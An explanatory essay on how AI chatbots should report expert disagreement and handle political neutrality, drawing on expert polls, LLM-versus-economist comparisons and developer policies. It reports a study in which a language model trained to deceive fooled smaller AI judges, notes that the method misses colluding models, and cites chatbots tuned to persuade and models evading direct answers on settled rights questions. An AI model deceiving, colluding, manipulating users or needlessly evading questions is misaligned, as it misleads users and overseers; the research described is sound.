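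In Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004), people give their own answer and predict how many others will give each answer. An answer earns more points when it is more common than people predicted. If 30% of people answer "yes" but the average prediction was 20%, "yes" earns about ln(0.30/0.20) = 0.41 and "no" earns ln(0.70/0.80) = −0.13. People also earn points for good predictions. People tend to think their own opinion is more common than others think it is, so each person should expect to score best by answering honestly. The method can bring out what people believe, but those beliefs can be wrong, as when physicians in 1800 believed in bleeding their patients.

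Reciprocal scoring, which Ezra Karger and other forecasting researchers proposed in 2021, is meant for questions that will not resolve for decades. It rewards forecasters for coming close to the median forecast of a separate group of skilled people. If they expect that group to work hard and reason well, their best guess at its forecast is their own honest estimate. But the superforecasters and specialists who underestimated AI's chance of Olympiad gold would have earned good reciprocal scores on that question, because their forecasts were only about six points apart, even though both were more than 90 points from the outcome.

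*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies peer prediction to language models. A small "expert" model predicts one model's answer to a question, then predicts it again after reading another model's answer. The second model earns a higher score if its answer improved the prediction. In one experiment, the researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters to deceive, which lowered its accuracy. Training on peer prediction scores then recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. AI judges that simply graded the answers did worse than guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size.

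The 37,000 questions in these tests had known answers, which the researchers hid during training and used afterwards to measure accuracy. The method's mathematical guarantee covers one deceptive participant among honest ones, but not a group that colludes. In the training experiment, the participants were four copies of the same Llama model, one of which was told to lie. The three honest copies could expose the liar, but they had learned from the same text and would tend to make the same mistakes. Peer prediction had little effect on models that had not first been trained to deceive.

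## What should an AI say when the experts disagree?

Copies of one AI model can share a mistake because they learned from the same text. On a disputed question of fact, people can compare a chatbot's answer with the views of human specialists, although specialists can share mistakes too.

Economists' views on the minimum wage have changed greatly. In a poll from the late 1940s, 90% of economists agreed that raising it increased unemployment among minimum-wage workers, according to Equitable Growth's *Appreciating the new economics of the minimum wage*. In 1994 David Card and Alan Krueger compared fast-food restaurants in New Jersey, which had just raised its minimum wage, with restaurants in neighbouring Pennsylvania, which hadn't. They found no sign that the increase had reduced employment. Critics disputed their data and methods. Economists have been "at each other's throats ever since",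 according to a *Wall Street Journal* article quoted in *The 30-Year Debate Over the Minimum Wage Is Still Not Settled* (Jayakumar, 2026).

An adviser who reported the majority view in 1950 would have sounded certain about a claim that many economists now doubt. Someone who asks a chatbot the same question today needs to know how widely economists agree and how reliable their agreement is as evidence.

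### When agreement counts as evidence

In *When is consensus knowledge based?*, the philosopher Boaz Miller argues that outsiders who can't check a claim may infer that it is true from experts' agreement when knowledge is the best explanation of that agreement. People reason the same way when they hear squeaks in the kitchen, find chewed cheese and a small hole under the cupboard, and conclude that there is a mouse.

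Miller names three conditions that make knowledge the best explanation of a consensus. The experts must share standards of evidence and use their terms in the same way, because otherwise they may agree only in words. Several kinds of evidence must support the same conclusion. The group must also be socially diverse, which makes a shared bias less likely. A consensus can meet each condition more or less fully, and it doesn't have to be unanimous. A few scientists deny that HIV causes AIDS, but Miller still counts the wide agreement that it does as a consensus.

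The economists of the late 1940s probably did badly on the second condition, because their view followed largely from one textbook argument, that employers buy less labour when it costs more. The case against smoking was much stronger because studies of patients, experiments on animals and the chemistry of tar all supported it.

Varied evidence matters partly because it makes the experts' mistakes less likely to coincide. Suppose n experts each estimate a quantity with errors of the same typical size, and the errors of any two experts have a correlation of ρ. Their average is then as accurate as the average of

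n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent experts. If ρ is 0.2, a hundred experts are worth about 4.8 independent ones, and no number of experts is worth more than 5. If ρ is 1, as with Goldman's disciples who repeat whatever their master believes, a thousand experts count as one.

Coady objects in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle about followers isn't true in general. It can fail, for example, when followers are good at choosing whom to follow. If every doctor in a hospital sends their own relatives to the same surgeon, their trust is evidence about the surgeon, even if none of them has watched the surgeon operate.

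Outsiders can look for some of these signs themselves. Elizabeth Anderson, in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, argues that citizens who can't judge the science can still judge whether trustworthy experts agree about it. She gives more weight to researchers in the field than to scientists from other fields, and looks for conflicts of interest and for people who keep repeating a claim without answering objections. On global warming, she finds that anyone with an ordinary education and access to the Web can easily make this judgment. Yet surveys show that public opinion differs from the scientific consensus, so many people either don't check or don't accept what they find.

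### Agreement that comes from training or pressure

Experts often have the same teachers, read the same journals and depend on each other for jobs, so they might agree whether or not they are right. Miller's example is a 1956 report on atomic radiation from the US National Academy of Sciences. Leading geneticists wrote it as a consensus statement, although they disagreed strongly about which doses were safe. They worried that physicists would take over the subject if geneticists looked divided, and they thought the public couldn't cope with scientific uncertainty. A reader in 1956 would have learned nothing about radiation from the consensus, because the geneticists would have claimed to agree anyway.

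The best reply is to ask whether the experts would have agreed even if the claim had been false. The history of minimum wage research is fairly encouraging. Economists had learned from the same textbooks and had strong reasons to expect job losses, but many changed their minds after a study contradicted them. Card later shared a Nobel prize for this kind of work, so the profession rewarded someone who helped overturn a common view. But the change took more than forty years. The reply is weaker for a small field in which one organisation pays for most of the research, since few people there could risk publishing a contrary result.

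A poll of individual experts avoids one of the problems with the 1956 report, because nobody has to sign a joint text.

### One poll, vote by vote

The Clark Center's *US Economic Experts Panel* and its European counterpart include more than 80 economists, who vote on statements about policy and can add comments. The centre is part of the University of Chicago. In 2013 it asked 38 economists whether low-skilled workers would find it noticeably harder to get a job if the federal minimum wage rose to $9 an hour, from $7.25. The Clark Center published these results:

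| | Economists | Share of all 38 | Share weighted by confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | 13 | 34% | 40% |
| Uncertain | 9 | 24% | 22% |
| Disagreed | 12 | 32% | 38% |
| No opinion or no answer | 4 | 11% | |

The economists also rated their confidence from 1 to 10. An option's weighted share is the total confidence of the people who chose it, divided by the total confidence of everyone who voted. Excluding the four who gave no opinion, the unweighted shares are 38%, 26% and 35%. Weighting changes the shares very little. It mainly reduces the uncertain group's share, because that group's average confidence was about a fifth lower than the others'.

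Weighting a poll by confidence may not make it more accurate. Gürdal and Torul (2026), in *Silicon Experts*, studied 45,983 votes by the centre's panellists and found that the most confident economists were less likely than moderately confident ones to agree with the panel's most common answer. People may be especially sure of an opinion when they have had to defend it against colleagues.

The 13–12 split may partly reflect how the economists read the word "noticeably". Richard Schmalensee thought there would surely be some effect but called "noticeably" a reach. David Cutler expected work to be a bit harder to find and also hesitated over the word. Joseph Altonji expected a small negative effect. Two economists could therefore expect the same small loss of jobs and vote differently. Since September 2022 the centre has used only two words for the size of an effect. "Substantial" means large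 enough to matter, and "measurable" means that its direction is clear.

Other economists disagreed about the evidence itself. Michael Greenstone wrote that it showed "pretty decisively" that there was no effect on employment, while Caroline Hoxby argued that high unemployment among low-skilled workers showed that their wages were already too high.

The 34% agreement rate is not the probability that the statement is true. Ten economists who are each 60% sure of a statement might all vote "agree", and the poll would then show 100% agreement.

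Poll results also depend on who is asked and what the question is. In 2015 the centre asked its economists whether a minimum wage of $15 by 2020 would substantially reduce low-wage employment. The Washington Examiner's *Economists split on how $15 minimum wage hits jobs* reports that 26% agreed, 24% disagreed and 38% were uncertain. In the same year the Employment Policies Institute surveyed 166 US economists about the same wage. American Experiment's *72% of US based economists oppose a federal minimum wage of $15.00* reports that 83% expected negative effects on youth employment and 52% expected them on adult employment. The two polls don't contradict each other, because the second surveyed different economists and didn't ask whether the effects would be substantial.

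A good answer to a user's question about the minimum wage could, in one paragraph, give the proposed wage, the date of the poll and the numbers on each side, and explain that several economists expected an effect too small to call noticeable. Commenting on a later poll about $15, Hans-Joachim Voth told the Clark Center that employers will want fewer workers once the minimum wage is high enough, but that nobody knows how high that is. The AI could also ask where the user lives, because the answer is likely to differ between a state where most workers already earn more than $15 and one where many don't.

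The answer should also keep the effect on jobs separate from the question of whether to raise the minimum wage, which depends partly on values. In the 2013 poll, 47% of the economists thought the costs of a $9 minimum were small enough to make it a desirable policy, and 11% disagreed.

### Different results from the same data

*Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), by Raphael Silberzahn, Eric Uhlmann and colleagues, shows that experts often don't need to be biased to disagree. In the study, 29 teams with 61 analysts in total used the same records of football matches from four European leagues to work out whether referees were more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin.

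Twenty teams found a statistically significant tendency for dark-skinned players to get more red cards, and nine didn't. The teams' odds ratios, where 1 means no difference, ranged from 0.89 to 2.93. The median was 1.31, meaning that the odds of a red card were 31% higher for dark-skinned players. The estimates at the two ends had wide margins of error, so the teams disagreed less than the range suggests.

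The teams had made different but defensible choices. Defenders may get more red cards than strikers, for instance, so some teams adjusted for a player's position. The 29 teams used 21 different combinations of such adjustments. The analysts' beliefs before they started didn't explain the differences in their results, and neither did their expertise or their colleagues' ratings of their methods.

Economists who study the minimum wage make similar choices. They can compare a state that raised its minimum wage with all other states, or compare only the counties on either side of the state's border. Neighbouring counties are more alike, but workers and employers can move between them. An AI explains the dispute better by describing this choice than by describing the economists' politics.

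It could also describe how much the results vary between methods, but AI analyses of the data may understate that variation. According to gentic.news, a news aggregator, researchers gave AI agents the same data and instructions that human teams had received in an earlier study of this kind. The agents' results were close to the middle of the human results but varied much less, and none were extreme. An agent might therefore be a good choice for a single estimate, but someone who got similar results from ten agents could easily underestimate how much the result depends on the method.

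### False balance and false consensus

An AI can misreport expert opinion by presenting a settled question as open (false balance) or an open question as settled (false consensus).

The idea of false balance comes from criticism of journalism. *Balance as Bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004) examined 636 articles about global warming that four leading American newspapers published between 1988 and 2002. About 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to the warming and the view that it was entirely natural, although most climate scientists already accepted the first. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) explains that journalists often make this error with good intentions. They want to present both sides so that readers can make up their own minds, which works for opinions but not for verifiable facts.

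*Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) tested three language models for sycophancy and found that none drifted into false balance when users doubted settled science. Llama roughly tripled its use of phrases that assert a scientific consensus when users were sceptical, while Mistral's answers showed no reliable change. This resistance didn't always carry over to other subjects.

Llama's response is reassuring when the user doubts that vaccines work, but its wording changed because of the user's attitude, while the evidence stayed the same. A model that becomes firmer whenever a user sounds doubtful could easily claim a consensus that doesn't exist on a question like the minimum wage, where the doubter may have a good point.

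Reporting how the experts voted helps an AI avoid presenting a settled question as open or an open one as settled, because it doesn't have to decide exactly when a question becomes settled. Readers can see the difference between a 97–3 split and a 34–32 split. The AI still has to choose how much space to give each side, and three pages on the views of the 3% would mislead readers even if the percentages were right.

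### How closely AI answers match expert polls

Gürdal and Torul compared 15 language models with the Clark Center's panels on 885 economic statements from 2011 to 2026. They told each model that it was an expert academic economist and had it choose one of five options, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". They counted a match when the model chose the same option as most panellists.

The rate of exact matches with the panel's most common answer ran from 45.2% for Grok 4.1 to 64.6% for Gemini 3.0 Flash, and most models came within one step of that answer more than 88% of the time. The panellists chose the most common answer only 52.4% of the time, and 13 of the 15 models did better than that. So a typical model gives the most common answer more reliably than a typical economist does. A model's answer is therefore useful to someone who wants to know the most common view, but it doesn't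 tell them how many economists disagree.

The models also used the five options differently from the economists. The table leaves out panellists who gave no opinion.

| | Economists | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 16% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Agree | 41% | 50% | 64% | 60% | 49% |
| Uncertain | 26% | 33% | 20% | 12% | 1% |
| Disagree | 14% | 16% | 16% | 20% | 44% |
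| Strongly disagree | 4% | 2% | 1% | 6% | 7% |

Some of this difference is harmless. A model that always chose the panel's most common answer would seldom answer "uncertain", because uncertain economists are usually a minority. But Grok 4.1 answered "uncertain" to fewer than 1 in 100 statements and matched the panel less often than any other model. It also reported an average confidence of 8.4 out of 10, compared with 5.8 for the economists, and was almost as confident about statements that divided them as about the others. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lowered its confidence the most on divisive statements.

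The models' answers were furthest from the economists' most common answer when the economists were divided. Gürdal and Torul treat this as a weakness, and it may be one, but their scoring makes some of the gap unavoidable. In the 2013 poll, "agree" was the most common answer by 13 votes to 12. A model that answered "uncertain" would have counted as wrong, even though "uncertain" is arguably a better summary of that split.

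The gap in variety is harder to explain away. Gürdal and Torul counted how often two models, or two economists, gave the same answer to a statement:

| | Statements with most agreement among economists | Statements with least agreement among economists | All statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI models | 79.6% | 61.0% | 69.4% |
| Two economists | 46.5% | 31.2% | 39.1% |

Someone who asks three chatbots about a disputed policy will often get the same answer from all three, even when three economists would have disagreed. Choosing chatbots from different companies makes little difference to this. Two models agreed 70.8% of the time when they came from the same company and 69.2% when they came from different ones.

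Studies in other fields have found a similar pattern. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared answers from AI and three experts to questions about published studies of microbes and cancer. The AI answers overlapped with each other more than the experts' answers did. They also tended to include points from all three experts instead of resembling just one expert's answer, which is a strength in a summary.

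Asking a model to play many experts may not fully reproduce the variety of real experts' views. In *Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025), simulated physicists and philosophers came fairly close to real ones on average when asked whether scientific theories describe the world as it really is. In one comparison, though, the real people's scores were spread almost evenly over the scale, while the simulated scores formed a bell curve.

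The majority view that a model reports may also lean to one side. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (2026) found that models judged economic causes and effects more accurately when the evidence favoured government intervention than when it favoured leaving markets alone. The gap was 20.2 percentage points in healthcare and 14.7 in welfare, and smaller for labour and trade. Gürdal and Torul's results were more mixed. Most models' votes matched those of market-oriented economists slightly more often, but the reasons the models gave were usually closer to those of economists who favour intervention. A user who sees only one answer cannot notice either tendency.

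These studies all had models give opinions, so none of them shows how well a model can estimate a panel's votes, which is what a user needs from a report on a dispute. A test of this would be simple to score. For example, a chatbot might estimate that 60% of the voting economists agreed in 2013, 20% were uncertain and 20% disagreed, when the real shares were 38%, 26% and 35%. Its error would be half the sum of the three gaps, or about 22 percentage points, which is the share of votes that would have to move for the estimate to match the real vote.

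### When evidence moves faster than surveys

An expert survey can soon go out of date, and the model reporting it may be even more out of date. Gürdal and Torul tested whether a model's errors jumped on statements published just after its training data ended. Gemini 1.5 Pro's average error rose by 0.21 of a step on the five-option scale, while Claude 3 Haiku's didn't change detectably. Both models are old, and current chatbots can search for recent polls, but a recent poll may not exist.

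The minimum wage is an example. Jayakumar also quotes a November 2025 headline from *The Economist* reporting that economists were getting "cold feet about high minimum wages". This suggests that opinion has shifted since the 2015 poll on a $15 minimum wage, but the headline doesn't provide an updated percentage.

Opinion can shift more quickly on AI. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists and AI specialists between October 2025 and February 2026. AI then progressed faster than many forecasters had expected. The survey remains useful because it found that the experts disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive. News of faster progress should therefore change some of their forecasts but leave most of the disagreement in place.

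Some researchers use AI to follow a debate through its publications instead of waiting for a poll of experts. *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?* (2026) does this for high-temperature superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance at unusually high temperatures. One explanation of how they work dominated the early literature, but new materials and techniques later split the field between several. Opinion also differed between families of materials, so a single percentage for the whole field would have been misleading. The researchers warn that their method picks up any bias in the literature and that frequently cited papers aren't always right.

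A chatbot that relies on an old survey should give the survey's date, describe the main evidence since then and explain which side that evidence favours. It shouldn't guess a new percentage for experts whom nobody has polled.

### Accurate reports of mistaken experts

A chatbot that matches expert opinion perfectly has reported it faithfully, but its answer is true only if the experts are right. Suppose the majority of experts is right on 80% of a certain kind of yes-or-no question, and a chatbot reports the majority view correctly 90% of the time. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, the chatbot's answer is true when both are right or both are wrong:

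0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74.

Perfect reporting would raise this to at most 80%, the experts' own record. For most disputed questions, nobody knows the experts' record because the disputes haven't ended. In the persuasion tournament, forecasters and specialists gave similar forecasts of AI progress, and both groups were badly wrong.

Researchers who use expert consensus as a standard often acknowledge its limits. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) rated AI votes on policy as better when they were closer to expert consensus on five subjects, including vaccination, genetically modified crops and free trade. It also warned that consensus may change and doesn't guarantee correctness.

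The standard also penalises anyone who is right before the experts are. In 1950, an economist who doubted that a modest rise in the minimum wage would cost many jobs would have disagreed with 90% of the profession. An AI could one day be in the same position, since AI systems already find proofs that specialists had missed. But a user can't check an unusual opinion about wages the way a program can check a proof. An AI that disagrees with most experts can still be useful if it gives their view first, then its own view and its reasons, and makes clear which is which.

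## Which moral and political questions call for an AI to stay neutral?

A poll of economists can show what they expect a higher minimum wage to do to jobs, but not whether better pay for many workers is worth the loss of work for a few. No profession has the authority to settle that question. Developers therefore have to decide whether a chatbot should give a verdict, set out the main positions or decline to answer when someone asks a moral or political question.

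Giving a verdict is the quickest way to help someone who votes tomorrow, but the user can't check it, and a bad verdict reaches everyone who asks. Setting out the positions leaves the decision to the user, who may not have time to weigh them. Declining to answer keeps the chatbot out of the dispute but can keep people from information they need. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, mention minority groups who need to know their rights. They also describe a reply that avoids the question without refusing it. If a user asks what share of the budget should go to schools, a chatbot might answer that the current share is 30%. Some users will take that as approval of the figure, even if it is true.

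### How much chatbots can change political opinions

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues randomly assigned voters to talk to a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates in an election. Before the 2024 US presidential election, likely Trump voters who talked to a pro-Harris chatbot moved 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale. That is about four times the effect earlier research found for video advertisements in the 2016 and 2020 campaigns. A pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters by 1.5 points. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points.

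Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in the UK. A model optimised for persuasion moved opinions by an average of 15.9 points out of 100, and by 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed. Extra training raised persuasiveness by up to 51% and better instructions by up to 27%, while tailoring the arguments to each person made little difference. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

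The researchers told these chatbots to persuade, so the results are closer to what a campaign could achieve than to the effect of an ordinary answer. The results still matter for neutrality because the chatbots in both studies persuaded people mainly with facts and evidence. A chatbot could therefore shift opinions by choosing which facts to mention, without stating a verdict or a falsehood.

A small slant matters when a chatbot has many users. Suppose 10 million people ask one about a referendum, and its slant leads one in a hundred to switch sides. That moves 100,000 votes in the same direction. If those people had asked their friends instead, the friends' different slants would mostly have cancelled out. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's description of the character it wants Claude to have, gives a similar reason for Claude to be cautious about promoting its own views.

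### When is a question open?

Teachers had to decide when to stay neutral long before chatbots existed. They can teach directively, aiming to have pupils accept an answer, or nondirectively, helping pupils weigh the alternatives. According to *What is a controversial issue?* (2012), teachers should teach settled issues directively and controversial ones nondirectively. Philosophers of education disagree about how to tell which issues are settled.

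Michael Hand's *What Should We Teach as Controversial?* (2008) defends an epistemic criterion: a question is open only if people can hold contrary views on it without going against reason and evidence. The number of people on each side doesn't matter, so the existence of Holocaust deniers doesn't make the Holocaust an open question. Some moral views also fail this test, such as a defence of slavery based on the false claim that enslaved people don't mind it. Hand still defends the criterion in *Revisited* (2025), where he answers critics' worries about applying it to values.

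Tillson (2023) argues in *On Deciding The Aims and Content of Public Schooling* that schools should encourage pupils to believe things in proportion to the evidence. This makes the epistemic criterion a matter of degree, without a sharp line between settled and open questions. Tillson adds that schools have more reason to teach a subject when a false belief about it is harmful, as with whether masks reduce the spread of a virus.

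A simpler criterion is whether the public is divided. A developer can apply it with an opinion poll, without judging who is right. But the developer still has to decide how large a minority must be before a question counts as open. The criterion also gives terrible answers when many people are wrong. In the United States in 1850, it would have required a chatbot to stay neutral on slavery.

According to a summary on the U.S. Intellectual History Blog, the philosopher Emily Robertson distinguishes questions that divide experts from much of the public, such as climate change, from questions that only experts dispute, such as the cause of high-temperature superconductivity.

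Under a shared-values criterion, an AI should stay neutral on a question unless values that all reasonable citizens accept can settle it. The criterion comes from public reason liberalism, whose supporters think that school policies and the reasons for them must be acceptable to politically reasonable people. A chatbot that followed it in a democracy would say that racial discrimination is wrong, because it conflicts with equal citizenship, but would stay neutral on whether God exists.

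Chatbots serve people in many countries, so developers also have to decide whose shared values count. In *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (Axios, 2026), Amanda Askell, who led the work on Anthropic's constitution, says there is "a kind of shared ethics across people and cultures", such as wanting respect and disliking manipulation. But the constitution's emphasis on privacy and self-determination is distinctively Western, according to Rozenshtein's *The Moral Education of an Alien Mind* (2026), and many traditions put family or community first. Both can be right, since two people who value respect may disagree about whether it requires a daughter to accept her parents' choice of husband.

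### The criteria applied to three questions

The criteria often agree. All of them would let a chatbot say today that slavery is wrong. They give different results for these questions:

| | Reason and evidence | Public division | Shared values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are humans causing global warming? | Settled | Open where many people doubt it | Settled, if established science counts as shared |
| Is it wrong to eat meat? | Open | Settled in most countries, because few people think so | Open |
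| Should schools turn away unvaccinated children? | Vaccine safety settled, exclusion open | Depends on the country | Open |

On global warming, a chatbot that followed public opinion would present both sides as equally credible wherever enough people doubted the science. Shared values alone can't show what causes the warming. The philosopher John Rawls, whose work inspired much of public reason liberalism, allowed citizens to appeal to the conclusions of science when these are not controversial. But applying that rule requires first deciding whose doubts make a conclusion controversial, so the shared-values criterion depends on one of the other criteria discussed here.

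If the chatbot followed public opinion on meat, it would reassure Eleanor, the woman who began to worry about eating it, as if nobody had a serious case against it, even though philosophers have strong arguments on both sides. The shared-values criterion leaves the question open because equal citizenship doesn't cover animals. The epistemic criterion also leaves it open, but could settle it if the arguments on one side failed.

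The vaccination question is partly about facts and partly about values. Evidence can settle whether the measles vaccine is safe. Whether a school should be allowed to exclude an unvaccinated child depends on how to weigh other children's health against the parents' freedom and the child's education, and most citizens value all three. A good reply would therefore answer the safety question directly, to avoid misleading people about the evidence, and set out the positions on exclusion, to avoid presenting a value judgement as science.

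The epistemic criterion gives the most sensible results for these questions, but it relies on the developer to judge what reason allows. When the great majority of economists still agreed that minimum wages reduce employment, a developer would probably have called that question settled. Treating settledness as a matter of degree, as Tillson does, makes such mistakes less harmful on factual questions, because a chatbot can say how strong the evidence is. The strength of moral arguments is harder to measure, so a developer has good reason to call a moral question settled only when reason and shared values support the same answer.

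### Why complete neutrality is impossible

Fisher and colleagues argue that every reply on a political topic takes some position. Centrist views are political too, so a chatbot can't become neutral by moving to the middle. Even a policy of hearing every side favours tolerance and civility over views that reject them.

An AI also takes sides through its wording and its choice of what to include. When it discusses taxing inheritances, it has to name the tax, and "estate tax" and "death tax" favor different parties. When it discusses abortion, it has to choose between "fetus" and "unborn child" or alternate between them. If it summarizes only two positions, it leaves out people who hold a third.

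Staying silent favours whichever side is already stronger. Fisher and colleagues cite the argument that neutral countries often help the more powerful side in a war. For example, a chatbot that refused to discuss abolition in 1850 would have helped slaveholders.

Nobody can fully verify neutrality either. An assessor who looks at consequences can't know how an answer will affect politics in the long run, and one who looks at intentions can't directly observe what the developer intended. A model's answers also vary, so a model that is neutral on average can still give one user a slanted answer.

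These arguments show that an AI can't be completely neutral, but a reply that gives each side's best arguments in terms its supporters accept is still less partisan than a campaign leaflet. The argument about silence applies most strongly to refusals, because a chatbot that sets out both positions gives the weaker side's case to people who might never have heard it. Verdicts wouldn't reliably help the weaker side, because the developer would choose them, and the largest developers are among the world's most powerful companies.

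### Approximating neutrality

Fisher and colleagues accept a point from the philosopher Joseph Raz that neutrality can be a matter of degree. They propose eight ways to approximate it:

- **In a single reply:** refuse, avoid the question, set out all reasonable views, or take a side and label the reply as biased.
- **Across one system:** answer everyone alike, reflect each user's own politics, or publish the system's leanings, for example on a "political nutrition label" modelled on food packaging.
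- **Across all systems:** encourage a range of AI systems with different leanings, so that users can compare them.

Each approach has a drawback. Labels don't fully protect users. Fisher and colleagues cite research in which biased models influenced people who knew about the bias. Reflecting a user's politics is hard to distinguish from sycophancy. Variety works only if systems differ, but when Gürdal and Torul compared models with economists, models from different companies agreed with each other almost as often as models from the same company did.

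Setting out all reasonable views keeps users best informed, but the developer has to decide which views are reasonable. This approach can also lead a chatbot to treat too much as open. Fisher and colleagues asked several models about rights in the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights, such as freedom from slavery, and wanted direct answers. GPT-4o answered directly 64.6% of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet set out several positions in 68.8% of replies and avoided the question in another 16.7%. On questions about political opinions, GPT-4o set out several positions 99.3% of the time, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side without saying so in about 21% of replies.

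These models are several generations old, and the test had only 48 questions about rights. GPT-4o classified the replies, and human checkers agreed with 75% of its labels in a small sample. The researchers also made a political judgement when they chose which questions to treat as settled. Eight countries, including Saudi Arabia and South Africa, abstained when the United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948.

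### Developers' rules

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company's models should behave. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists its rules, including "Assume an objective point of view" and "Present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum". Both are user-level rules, meaning defaults that a user can change. In *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), OpenAI describes the aim as keeping ChatGPT objective by default, with the user in control. Under another Model Spec rule, no topic is off limits apart from a set of safety restrictions, so refusing is not the normal way to stay neutral.

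In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), OpenAI says it wants models to follow the instructions of OpenAI, developers and users in a fixed order of priority, rather than pursue their own idea of what benefits humanity, because it values human autonomy and intellectual freedom. One objection is that even an objective answer requires deciding which context is important. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* calls it naive or disingenuous to suggest that such context can be separated from controversy.

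Anthropic published a list of ideal behaviours in November 2025, in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025). Claude should:

- avoid unsolicited political opinions and lean towards balanced information
- stay accurate and comprehensive on any topic
- give the best case for most viewpoints when asked, in terms that their supporters would accept
- represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus
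- prefer neutral terms to politically loaded ones
- engage respectfully with different views and generally avoid unsolicited judgement or persuasion

The constitution of January 2026 repeats most of this list, almost word for word, as Claude's default. Anthropic compares Claude's reticence to that of professionals who deal with the public. A doctor may have firm views on abortion law but not mention them to patients.

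Anthropic's documents combine several criteria for which questions count as open. The test of "empirical or moral consensus" depends on how far people agree, but Anthropic doesn't specify which people. One character trait it has trained Claude on applies to complex issues on which "reasonable people can disagree", which is closer to Hand's criterion. Another trait names abortion, gun control and immigration, which divide the American public.

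The constitution also forbids "epistemic cowardice", which means giving deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy or placate people. Claude may keep an opinion to itself, but it shouldn't pretend that the evidence is unclear when it isn't. Claude can write a one-sided persuasive essay if a user asks for one, because both know that the essay doesn't state Claude's own view. In such cases, neutrality means helping each side equally. Anthropic and other developers test for this by sending matching requests from opposing sides to a model.

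These defaults don't apply to every product that uses Claude. A business that builds on the model can turn off balanced perspectives, for example to provide one-sided arguments for debate practice. Its users may therefore get a partisan answer, even though Anthropic aims for even-handedness. Anthropic still doesn't let businesses have Claude deceive users in harmful ways.

Anthropic concedes that its approach to ethics is "not fully neutral". The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* goes further, treating a trait about respecting traditional values as a response to political demands in the United States. The timing partly supports this reading. Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic published its list of traits as the Trump administration stepped up its campaign against "woke AI". However, Anthropic says it has trained models on such traits since early 2024,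 before that administration took office.

### The US government's rules

In July 2025, President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which sets two principles for the language models that federal agencies buy. "Truth-seeking" requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" requires them not to manipulate responses in favour of "ideological dogmas". The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as its example of a dogma, a choice that clearly favours one political side.

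The first principle resembles the epistemic criterion. The second gives no general way to tell a dogma from a reasonable view or a shared value. Suppose a federal employee asks a chatbot whether past discrimination explains part of the wealth gap between black and white Americans. Researchers have evidence on this factual question, but a supplier might worry that an accurate answer would look like DEI. The order allows developers to build in partisan judgements if the user asks for them or can readily see them, which is close to Fisher and colleagues' idea of labelling.

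The Office of Management and Budget followed with guidance for agencies in December 2025, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies. They must ask suppliers for an acceptable use policy, documentation of the model, resources for users, and a way for users to report answers that violate the principles. They may also ask for information such as the model's standing instructions, bias test results, and any changes made to comply with foreign regulations. If a supplier refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract.

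The guidance doesn't set a pass mark for neutrality or list the questions that count as open, so each agency has to judge for itself. It covers only what the government buys, and it exempts national security systems. But a developer that sells the same model to the government and the public may prefer to train it once, so the government's preferences could affect everyone's answers. The Department of Energy (2026) issued instructions in May for applying the principles to its own purchases. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

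## How can anyone tell whether an AI represents opposing positions fairly?

US agencies can now ask AI suppliers for the results of bias tests, but there is no standard test. Researchers have compared the replies that opposing sides receive, asked people on each side what they think of a reply, counted the views it contains, and checked it against what political parties said. These tests measure different things, so a model can do well on one and badly on another.

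### The same request from two sides

Anthropic's test uses pairs of requests on the same topic from opposing political sides, for example one for an essay in favour of stricter gun laws and one for an essay against them. The test has 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, including requests for persuasive essays, funny stories, summaries of research and the model's own opinion. An AI judge reads both replies and decides whether the model helped both sides with similar depth and evidence. A model that writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other does badly.

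The judge also records how often replies acknowledge opposing arguments and how often the model refuses. In the results that Anthropic published in November 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score for even-handedness, at 97%, and GPT-5 scored 89%. Four other models had these results:

| | Even-handed | Acknowledges opposing arguments | Refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | Almost never |
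| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% | 9% |

Small differences between these scores mean little because Claude, Grok and Llama ran with their standing instructions, which can change the score noticeably, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without any.

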